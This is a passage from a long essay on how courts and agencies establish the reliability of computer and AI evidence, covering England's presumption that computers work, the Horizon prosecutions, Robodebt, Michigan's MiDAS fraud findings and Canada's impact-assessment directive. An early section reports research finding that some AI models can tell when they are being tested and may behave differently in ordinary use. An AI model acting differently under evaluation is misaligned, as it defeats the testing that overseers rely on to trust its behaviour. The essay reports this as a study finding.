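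The system may also have changed since the test. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, warn judges that for many applications the algorithm in use today will differ from tomorrow's, and that courts will have to examine each system in its setting even when precedents exist. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, recommend that government agencies keep records of every version, including its parameters, so that the same inputs give the same output when somebody challenges a decision. They also recommend testing again after any non-trivial change, though people may disagree about what is trivial. Rerunning the old test on each new version takes little work because the correct answers already exist, but if a developer adjusts the system until it passes, the result is no longer good evidence of reliability.

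Language models can give different answers to the same question even when the version hasn't changed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of its measures scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and averages the result. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task scores 0.16. Both are 70% accurate, but only the first fails on a fixed set of tasks, which an organisation can learn not to give it. A deployer can run a doubtful case five times and treat disagreement as a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake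 five times.

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorisation. Bean and colleagues warn that the risk grows when new tests reuse old questions. In July 2026, NIST began offering developers voluntary tests on data it keeps private, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet help anyone defending a credit score. Some recent models can often tell when they are being tested, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench*. Test results mean less if those models behave differently in ordinary use.

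Finally, developers often evaluate their own systems, choosing the test, the cases and the results they publish. If a developer tries twenty worthless versions of a detector, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who habitually reports only the version that worked can therefore mislead people without being dishonest. Missing results cause similar trouble in forensic science, where the National Academies' guide cites critics who think published error rates are too low because examiners volunteered for the studies and many dropped out.

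*The Evidence Ladder* ranks proof in five levels:

1. the developer's own tests on selected data
2. simulations and checks against past cases
3. an audit by outsiders
4. a monitored field trial that the organisation can stop
5. certification followed by continuing review

For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those on welfare eligibility, it asks for a field trial and then certification. It concedes that this could burden small developers and suggests shared test suites.

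Independent testing is still patchy. NIST's January 2026 draft guide to automated testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to non-public information check the claims of the companies that build the most advanced models. The proposal does not cover companies that only deploy other firms' models, though these companies often make the decisions about individuals.

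### Track record and explanation

An organisation might offer an explanation of the output instead of a record of past accuracy. Suppose an agency stops a woman's benefits after its program flags her, and she asks for proof. The agency could show that full investigations found that 900 of the last 1,000 people the program flagged had broken the rules. Or it could explain that the program found two jobs registered under her name. The record makes it likely that the flag is right but gives her no specific claim to dispute. The explanation lets her reply that the second job belongs to someone else with the same name, but it does not show how often people with two registered jobs are breaking the rules.

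Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision can go wrong: the data about the person may be inaccurate, the software may misstate the law, or an official may misread the recommendation. An explanation can reveal all of these errors. But a probabilistic tool also makes some mistakes when everything works as designed, and only its track record shows how often. Explanations of complex models also need testing, because they are often simplified accounts that another method produces afterwards, and they may not match what the model did.

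PCAST thought a record of test results was essential, at least for methods that depend on an examiner's judgment. Researchers can test such a method even if it is a black box, by having many examiners judge many samples whose origin the researchers know and counting the mistakes. The US Department of Justice rejected the claim that only studies of this kind can establish error rates. The National District Attorneys Association went further and suggested that experience-based methods did not need validation studies. PCAST replied that it was unclear how else anyone could test them. Having a second examiner repeat the comparison, as some proposed, mostly shows whether two people agree.

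The argument for testing is stronger for software, since a program can work through thousands of known cases overnight and there is no professional experience to rely on instead. But some outputs have no known answer to test against. The National Academies' guide describes a New York murder case in which police had a DNA mixture from under the fingernail of the victim, a young boy. The program TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, Oral Hillary. Another program, STRmix, gave a likelihood ratio of 300,000 in favour of his being one of the contributors. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory had not validated the program internally, and Hillary was acquitted.

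Researchers can test how often such a program wrongly links people to samples, but there is no true value to check its likelihood ratios against, because they depend on modelling assumptions. The National Academies' guide therefore separates the reliability of a program's classifications from the reliability of its scores, and raises the possibility that courts need the source code to judge the scores. By the rule of three, confirming by testing alone that a program gives an innocent person such an incriminating score less than once in 300,000 tries would take about 900,000 comparisons in which no such score appears. The samples would also have to be as difficult as the one in the case.

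### Outputs that anyone can check

People can check some outputs directly, so they need neither a record of the system's past performance nor an explanation of how it produced the output. Computer-checked mathematical proofs are the clearest case. An AI system writes its proof in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean, which goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they take it to mean and that the proof rests on acceptable assumptions. They also have to trust the checker, but it is a far simpler program than the AI system, and they can use it on every proof.

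Some AI outputs in everyday decisions are easy to check. A clerk can look up a legal citation in a minute, and a spreadsheet can confirm a sum. When checking takes so little work, who has the burden hardly affects the total effort, and the proponent may as well check before relying on the output. A language model's summary of a case file is harder to check. A reader can compare each statement with the file, but to find out what the summary leaves out, she has to read the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

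Nobody can check a forecast when the decision-maker relies on it. If a program gives a defendant a 70% chance of reoffending, no fact available at sentencing can show whether that figure is right. A defendant who later stays out of trouble doesn't refute it either, since about three in ten people with that score are expected to. An evaluator can test the figure only over many cases, by checking whether about 70 of every 100 people with that score reoffend. Even then the record is incomplete, because nobody can observe what people sent to prison would have done if they had stayed free.

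## England's presumption that computers work correctly

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer evidence out of criminal courts in England and Wales unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. Since then, the courts have presumed that the computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. Under this presumption, the Post Office used figures from faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches.

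### Section 69 and its repeal

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the old section, which made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of any fact in it unless the proponent proved two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault did not affect the document or its accuracy.

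The burden of proving that a computer worked properly was often light. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and thought that courts would rarely need an expert. But the burden could also lead to disputes over irrelevant faults. *DPP v McKeown* (1997) reached the House of Lords because the clock in a breath-testing machine was wrong, although the clock did not affect the alcohol reading.

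The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, which section 69 did not address. Networks were making it harder for any one person to certify a system, and recipients of a printout from another organisation's computer often could not say how that computer had been running. The Commission concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on Bentham's Gaze, University College London's information security blog. Without section 69, the courts could apply to computers the presumption they already applied to mechanical instruments, that they were in order unless there was evidence to the contrary.

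The Commission recognised that a defendant might know nothing about the machine and so be unable to produce much evidence about it. It said that very little evidence might be enough if he could not be expected to produce more, and it believed that the courts would not convict someone merely for failing to produce evidence he could not produce. The vast majority of the people it consulted agreed that this would work fairly.

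The Post Office had asked for the change. It told the Commission in a 1995 letter that it would find it difficult to prosecute unless the courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, has told the House of Lords that the repeal was partly at the Post Office's request. The letter is good evidence of what the Post Office wanted, but weaker evidence that it swayed the Commission, which had its own reasons and broad support.

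Parliament repealed section 69 without replacing it. In principle, the presumption that followed requires the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the software was working correctly if the defendant shows that it may not have been. The Commission said in its report that the defendant would need to show very little, but no statute obliged judges to follow the report.

### What a sub-postmaster had to show

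Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches. From 1999 the Post Office equipped the branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count came up short, either money was missing or Horizon's figure was wrong, and a recount could not show which. The Post Office generally assumed that money was missing. It prosecuted sub-postmasters in its own name for offences such as theft and false accounting, so it was both the alleged victim and the prosecutor, and its supplier held the technical evidence.

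To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed some sign that a fault could have caused her shortfall. She saw only her own terminal, while Fujitsu kept the log of known errors and the detailed transaction data. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, and Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that the company had an office for doing so. The sub-postmaster could hardly ask for documents she didn't know existed. According to evidence before the public inquiry into the scandal, it was also Post Office policy to withhold signs of possible system failures from the people it was prosecuting.

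Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, got further than most in challenging Horizon. Her lawyers instructed a computing expert and repeatedly asked for Horizon data, but received only part of it. A jury convicted her of theft in 2010. The judge sent her to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant, on her son's tenth birthday, as Lord Arbuthnot recalled in the February 2026 debate in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). In the same debate, the Labour peer Lord Beamish described the case of June Tooby, who had used Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. She told the judge that the computer was wrong and explained why, which the Commission had thought might be enough, but he dismissed the idea out of hand.

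GRIP counts 736 sub-postmasters prosecuted over 15 years. Each was fighting a single case, usually without knowing how many others had reported the same trouble. The faults came to light only when about 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together, in *Bates v Post Office*. As a group they could pay for experts and press for disclosure, although the Post Office still resisted handing over the error log. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The case settled for about £58 million, of which legal and funding costs took some £46 million, or more than £80,000 for each claimant. Some of that money went on a separate dispute about the sub-postmasters' contracts, but the total gives an idea of what it cost to meet a threshold that the Commission had expected to be low. Appeal courts then quashed dozens of convictions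 individually, until Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

According to DIGIT, the government has blamed the miscarriages of justice on the prosecutor's deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, which kept sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and a defendant who had seen the error log could probably have rebutted the presumption. But the presumption also meant that the Post Office could win by withholding the log, which would have been riskier if it had needed to prove that Horizon was sound.

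Keeping section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters. If a store detective could vouch for a till, a Fujitsu engineer could presumably have vouched for Horizon, and Fujitsu employees did give evidence for the prosecution. Lord Beamish told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, while section 69 was still in force, and who learned only in February 2026 that her conviction had been overturned. Most convictions based on Capture also date from the years when section 69 applied. In June 2026 campaigners were still pressing the Post Office to accept that those convictions are unsafe, according to *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026).

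### Why "working" is the wrong question

The briefing note on Bentham's Gaze criticises both rules for assuming that a computer either works or does not. The presumption came from mechanical instruments, which usually fail because a part wears out or breaks. Computers fail mostly because of their software, where a fault may have been present since installation and appear only in unusual circumstances. All software contains such faults, and some look like normal behaviour. For example, a shortfall caused by a bug looks the same on the screen as one caused by theft. A computer's good record doesn't rule out a fault that nobody has seen before. Even when people know that something failed, they may be unable to find out whether the software or the user was responsible. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) adds that electronic evidence often depends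 on layers of components, where the reliability of one affects another.

Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and that a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. Most people would say that this system works, because it is right 99.99% of the time. With these invented figures, it also produces about 52 false shortfalls a year, slightly more than the number of sub-postmasters the Post Office prosecuted in an average year. Whether a particular shortfall is more likely to be theft or a bug depends on how often sub-postmasters steal, which a court can't infer from the system's accuracy rate.

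The briefing note therefore proposes a procedure in two stages, based on work by the barrister Paul Marshall, who represented sub-postmasters. It starts when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds and the evidence is important to the case. In the first stage, a reasonable and proportionate search has to produce:

- records of known bugs, their effects and what was done about them
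- the security and other standards that the organisation followed
- audit reports on the system and its management
- evidence that the organisation handles error reports and software changes properly
- evidence that a person with suitable knowledge and authority made the search
- assurance that nobody has tampered with the evidence

According to the note, any well-managed system already has these documents, so the search should be cheap, and if an organisation finds it onerous, that is a reason to doubt its management. The second stage, a detailed examination, follows only if the documents reveal poor management, a worrying number of bugs or a specific error that bears on the case.

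Under this procedure, the defendant receives the error log before she has to identify an error, the reverse of what happened in the Horizon prosecutions. Much still depends on what counts as "reasonable grounds". If a sub-postmaster's insistence that she took no money is enough, the procedure would probably have exposed Horizon's faults years earlier. Otherwise, she would still have to identify an error before receiving the log.

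The first-stage documents also suit accounting software better than AI. A branch account has a correct balance, and if the recorded balance is wrong, something malfunctioned. But the fraud detector that stopped Mr H's payment at Kroo was wrong without malfunctioning, and a bug log would not have revealed the error. For a system like that, a court needs the error rates from a validation study, which are not on the list.

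PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, made a similar point to the Ministry of Justice. It considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated because the justice system now uses outputs that are uncertain by nature, such as biometric matches to suspects and predictions of risk, as well as witness statements and crime reports written with generative AI. The project sorts systems into three tiers:

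1. rule-based or regulated systems
2. semi-automated technologies
3. complex probabilistic systems that use machine learning

It would also replace the term "computer evidence" with "digital evidence" and use "software-generated digital evidence" for the direct output of a computer process, as opposed to a recording of something a person did.

Tiers make it possible to require different proof for different systems. Evidence of correct operation may be enough for a program that applies fixed rules, but the proponent of a face-matching result should also have to show how often the system picks the wrong person. Horizon added and subtracted according to fixed rules, however, so it would presumably belong in the first tier. A reform that kept the presumption for that tier and scrutinised only AI would not scrutinise the system that caused the scandal.

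### The call for evidence

Governments resisted a review for years. As justice minister, James Cartlidge responded to calls for one by saying the presumption "has wide application and is rebuttable". But in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked the public whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut and what should replace it.

The Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI. Its examples were accounting programs like Horizon, automated fraud or plagiarism detectors, and automated reports based on records that staff enter into devices. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as messages, photographs, video, reports of data extracted from mobile phones, and breathalyser readouts.

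Breathalysers don't fit that distinction well. The machine measures a breath sample and its software calculates an alcohol level, so the readout is generated in much the same sense as a Horizon balance. The better reason for excluding breathalysers is that courts handle high volumes of driving offences, as the Ministry noted, and prosecutors would otherwise have to prove that the machine was working in every drink-driving case, even where the driver did not dispute the reading. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, also asked for clear definitions, regular reviews and disclosure, according to New Law Journal's *Computers not flawless, says Law Society* (2025).

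Ministers of both main parties had already used delay as an argument against reform. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden could impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones, his Labour successor, gave nearly the same answer that December. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it matters all the more that the law should apply to it. Delay is a strong argument against a rule that requires proof in every case, as section 69 did, but a much weaker one against a rule that requires proof only after a challenge, since the extra work then depends on how many defendants object and what grounds the courts accept.

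### The amendments of 2026

In February 2026, before the Ministry had responded to the evidence it had collected, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill, which would have brought back section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a law reform charity's briefing to Parliament, supported the amendment and cited AI and deepfakes as a further reason to act. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, said that civil courts had dealt with case citations invented by AI through practice directions, in some places very quickly. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment but asked the minister, Baroness Levitt, to return with a solution.

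In March she offered a different text, Amendment 21, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* reproduces. It would have removed the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence by any of three routes:

- nobody challenges it
- in the court's view, nobody can reasonably challenge it
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable

Court rules would have had to provide a reasonable opportunity for a challenge and set out the factors for judging reliability and weight.

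This largely answers the worry about delay, because an undisputed breathalyser reading would be admitted by the first route. But that route doesn't help defendants who don't suspect the software and so don't challenge it, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. The second route was presumably meant for evidence too solid to dispute, but its wording could also cover a system so opaque that nobody can work out how to dispute it. The amendment did not state who has to satisfy the court under the third route, although that would naturally be the party offering the evidence.

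Baroness Levitt called the amendment "extremely important", but after meeting her, Lord Arbuthnot was convinced that she wanted to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, instead of legislation. He said this might be right, but that it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment the same day, trusting the minister to continue but warning that problems could lie in the detail of the rules.

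Lord Arbuthnot also reported what the minister had written to him about other countries. By her account, French courts want proof that digital evidence is sound and unaltered. German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has passed tests under a formal protocol, and India has a strict statutory authentication procedure. He concluded that these countries are much stricter and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

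The comparison holds up best for India. Section 63 of its 2023 evidence statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, requires a certificate and a computer that was operating properly, in words very close to section 69. India has therefore kept roughly the rule that England repealed, including its weakness that an operator may wrongly certify a faulty system. French criminal courts are freer than the summary suggests. Article 427 of the Code of Criminal Procedure generally allows any kind of evidence, which the judge weighs according to personal conviction, and the best-known integrity requirement for electronic documents is in the Civil Code.

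German criminal judges also weigh evidence freely. The test protocols are suited to measuring devices such as speed cameras. If a device has official approval and the police used it as instructed, a German court can accept the reading unless there are concrete signs of an error. This resembles the English presumption, except that someone has tested the device beforehand. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also held that drivers can in principle obtain measurement data from outside the case file to look for signs of error. The sub-postmasters lacked both testing before use and access to the data.

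### Where the rule stands

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee then approved draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates.

The draft appears narrower than what the peers wanted. The minutes describe it as a way to promote compliance with sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 concerns business records. Under section 129, when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. Both sections already bind the courts, and section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated. Enforcing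 them would help when the data entered is wrong, the problem the Law Commission emphasised in the 1990s, but not when faulty software mishandles correct data.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee may lack the power to abolish the presumption. Its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it agreed its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers also belongs to the common law. If the same reasoning applies, the rules could make a prosecutor identify the system and disclose its error records, but only Parliament or the higher courts could abolish the presumption.

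Parliament passed the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without Amendment 21. The next set of amending rules, most of which took effect on 5 October 2026, contains nothing on computer evidence. As far as the published rules show, the presumption is still the law in December 2026, more than a year and a half after the call for evidence closed. Changes to the Criminal Procedure Rules would not affect civil claims, such as a customer's dispute with a bank over a payment. Lord Arbuthnot had asked the minister to pursue the Civil Procedure Rules as well.

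## Government agencies that act on a computer's finding

In England a rule of law let the Post Office rely on Horizon's figures. Australian social security law had no such rule, and a department had to establish that someone on benefits owed money before recovering it. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services nevertheless made hundreds of thousands of people disprove debts that a computer had calculated, by changing its procedures without any change in the law.

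### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report these earnings themselves. The tax office also receives income figures from employers, but often only as a total for the year. The scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the two sets of figures in four steps:

1. A program divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.
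2. It recalculated the benefit from those earnings and counted any excess as a possible debt.
3. The department wrote to the recipient, who could confirm the income or correct it, for example with old payslips.
4. If she did not reply, the department raised the debt from the averaged figures, often with a 10% penalty. It could then send debt collectors or seize her tax refund.

Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January she starts a job that pays $1,300 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned $16,900, and she owes nothing. Averaging spreads her earnings across the year at $650 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the program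 calculates that she should have received $220 a fortnight instead of $550. The supposed overpayment is 13 × $330 = $4,290, and the penalty brings it to $4,719.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explains that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. This is especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. These groups make up a large share of benefit recipients.

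Before Robodebt, the department treated a mismatch in tax data as a reason to investigate. According to the official inquiry's findings, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, compliance officers would examine the file, talk to the recipient and use their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. The department still had the legal burden of persuasion, but in practice recipients had to produce evidence to avoid a debt.

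Deanna Amato, a local government employee, never saw the letters about her debt of $2,754 because the department sent them to an old address. When she did not reply, it added a penalty and then took her tax refund, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). After she sued, the government cut the debt to $1.48, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. It conceded the case in November 2019. The Federal Court's order, quoted in the Canberra Times, states that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount each fortnight. The government also accepted that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful.

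The court made the order by consent, so no judge had to rule on a contested argument, but the reasoning is straightforward. An official needs some evidence that a debt exists. Averaging provided none for the relevant fortnights, and a recipient's silence could not substitute for that evidence.

The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income that month, and in 2020 it cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging. By then, according to The New Daily (2023), it had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. A $1.2 billion settlement in 2020 consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts and included $112 million in compensation.

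A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then examined how the scheme came about. It heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether Robodebt was legal. Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts.

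The inquiry also uncovered information that the 2020 settlement did not account for. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. The total cost to the government now exceeds $2.4 billion, more than three times what it had wrongly collected.

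### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went further than Robodebt by issuing accusations of fraud. The system compared claims with employers' wage records. When an employer had reported pay by the quarter, the agency spread it over the whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at once.

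MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire. If it received no satisfactory answer within about ten days, it recorded fraud without any employee reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. Michigan Public (2016) reported that people had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan's Auditor General found that many people had never received notice, and that only 8% of the findings were upheld on appeal.

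Fraud requires intent, so the agency was treating silence as evidence of intent. Silence is weak evidence when innocent people are also likely to be silent. Suppose 60% of people who had committed fraud ignored the questionnaire, and 50% of innocent people never saw it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so if the probability of fraud had been 50% beforehand, silence would raise it to only 55%.

According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), by May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of about 28,000 cases in a later round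 of reviews and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter.

The 93% figure therefore should not be applied to every case. A reversal also does not show that the person had received the right amount, since an honest mistake can cause an overpayment. But even at the lower rate, almost half of the accusations in the second round were wrong.

The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Lawyers sued for damages in 2015, and the state spent years arguing that the claimants had sued too late or could not claim damages from it. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million in compensation. InsuranceNewsNet's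 *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that the state also admitted using MiDAS to search for fraud in claims up to six years older than the system.

### Who holds the records, and who can afford to check

Agencies defend procedures like these by arguing that recipients know when they worked and have the payslips, and that an agency with hundreds of thousands of mismatches cannot investigate each one by hand.

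The first ground is reasonable when the question is about last month. By Hay and Spier's calculation, the burden should stay on the recipient if few findings are wrong or she can prove her case at little cost. At a 93% error rate, it should stay on her only if proof costs her less than about a thirteenth of what it costs the agency. At a 47.5% error rate, her costs could be at most about a tenth higher than the agency's.

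Robodebt recipients often had worse access to the records than the department did. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that recipients had to find payslips and bank statements going back several years. The department could have compelled others to produce the same documents. In Amato's case, it also had the earnings she had reported each fortnight. Her lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid argued that it neither properly evaluated those reports nor asked her employer to corroborate them.

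The second ground is stronger, because employers do not always answer. In the 2017 review, the Michigan agency reversed findings based on quarterly averages unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and it reported that employers were often hard to persuade. Some of the people it cleared for this reason had probably claimed benefits while working, so an agency that carries the burden of proof will fail to recover some genuine overpayments.

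But the agency does not have to investigate every mismatch. Suppose it writes to 1,000 people about a mismatch and 600 replies settle the matter. Asking the employers of the other 400, at $100 each, costs $40,000, or $40 per letter sent. If the average overpayment is $2,000, the inquiries pay for themselves once one in 20 of those 400 people owes money. If fewer do, billing all 400 without asking their employers would wrongly charge more than 380 people.

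### Due process when nobody can check a score

In the United States, the Constitution can impose a duty on an agency even where no statute does. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, and property includes a job held under a contract. How much process a court requires depends partly on how likely a mistake is and how much an additional safeguard would help.

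Between 2011 and 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a score from EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

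In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017) found that nobody outside SAS could check a teacher's score. SAS kept its code secret even from the school district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would have. The school district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. The court concluded that the accuracy of each score depended on the accuracy of all the others.

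The court in the Houston teachers' case relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers fired over drug tests. They could question the laboratory's director, but the samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that due process entitled them to run their own tests. The school district objected that it could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The Houston court replied that SAS could keep its secrets, but the district would have to drop the policy if the secrecy denied teachers due process.

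The ruling only allowed the claim to proceed to trial, and the parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to a press release reproduced in Ravitch (2017). The American Federation of Teachers added that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

This form of due process gives the affected person a way to find an error but does not require the agency to show that its method works. The court used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools that have some rational connection to a legitimate aim. Similar access to a machine-learning model could reveal a wrong input or a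 programming fault, but not the model's error rate.

A right to challenge helps only people who reach a hearing. The union's president identified 12 teachers whose contracts the district had ended over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

### Canada's duty to assess first

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before they start using a system, without waiting for a complaint. The Directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so it applies more broadly than the European right against solely automated decisions.

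The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's design, algorithm and data, and about the kind of decision and its effects. The weighted answers produce an impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high), which determines the department's other duties. At every level, the department must test its data for unintended bias and monitor the system's results. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that from level 2 the department must also have the system peer reviewed. At levels 3 and 4, a human must make the final decision. The department must give the people affected notice, an explanation that becomes more detailed as the impact rises, and information on how to contest the outcome.

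A department that followed these rules would probably have caught the flaw in Robodebt, since comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with real payslips would have exposed it. But the Directive lets each department score its own system and sets no maximum error rate. The Australian officials who disregarded legal advice might have disregarded a peer reviewer as well. The Directive is also an instruction to departments, so if a department ignores it, the person affected has to find another legal ground for challenging the decision.

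There is little evidence on how well departments comply. In 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when departments had published only about 20 impact assessments. Many of those tools do not make decisions about people, so not every missing assessment is a case of noncompliance. The number of assessments also depends heavily on which tools departments decide the requirement covers. For example, Chinook needs no assessment if it is only an interface, as the immigration authorities argued.

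The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, listed scope, explanation, peer review and the timing of published assessments among the directive's difficulties. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the responsibility of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

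### Generative AI and the agency's record

The United States took a similar approach in April 2025. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The requirements include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

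In the same month, officials of DOGE, a cost-cutting office under the president, ended more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars and institutions. One official had submitted short descriptions of the grants to ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He did not define the term or know how ChatGPT would interpret it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. The agency's acting chairman did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons on his list. He objected to some of the terminations, but DOGE overruled him.

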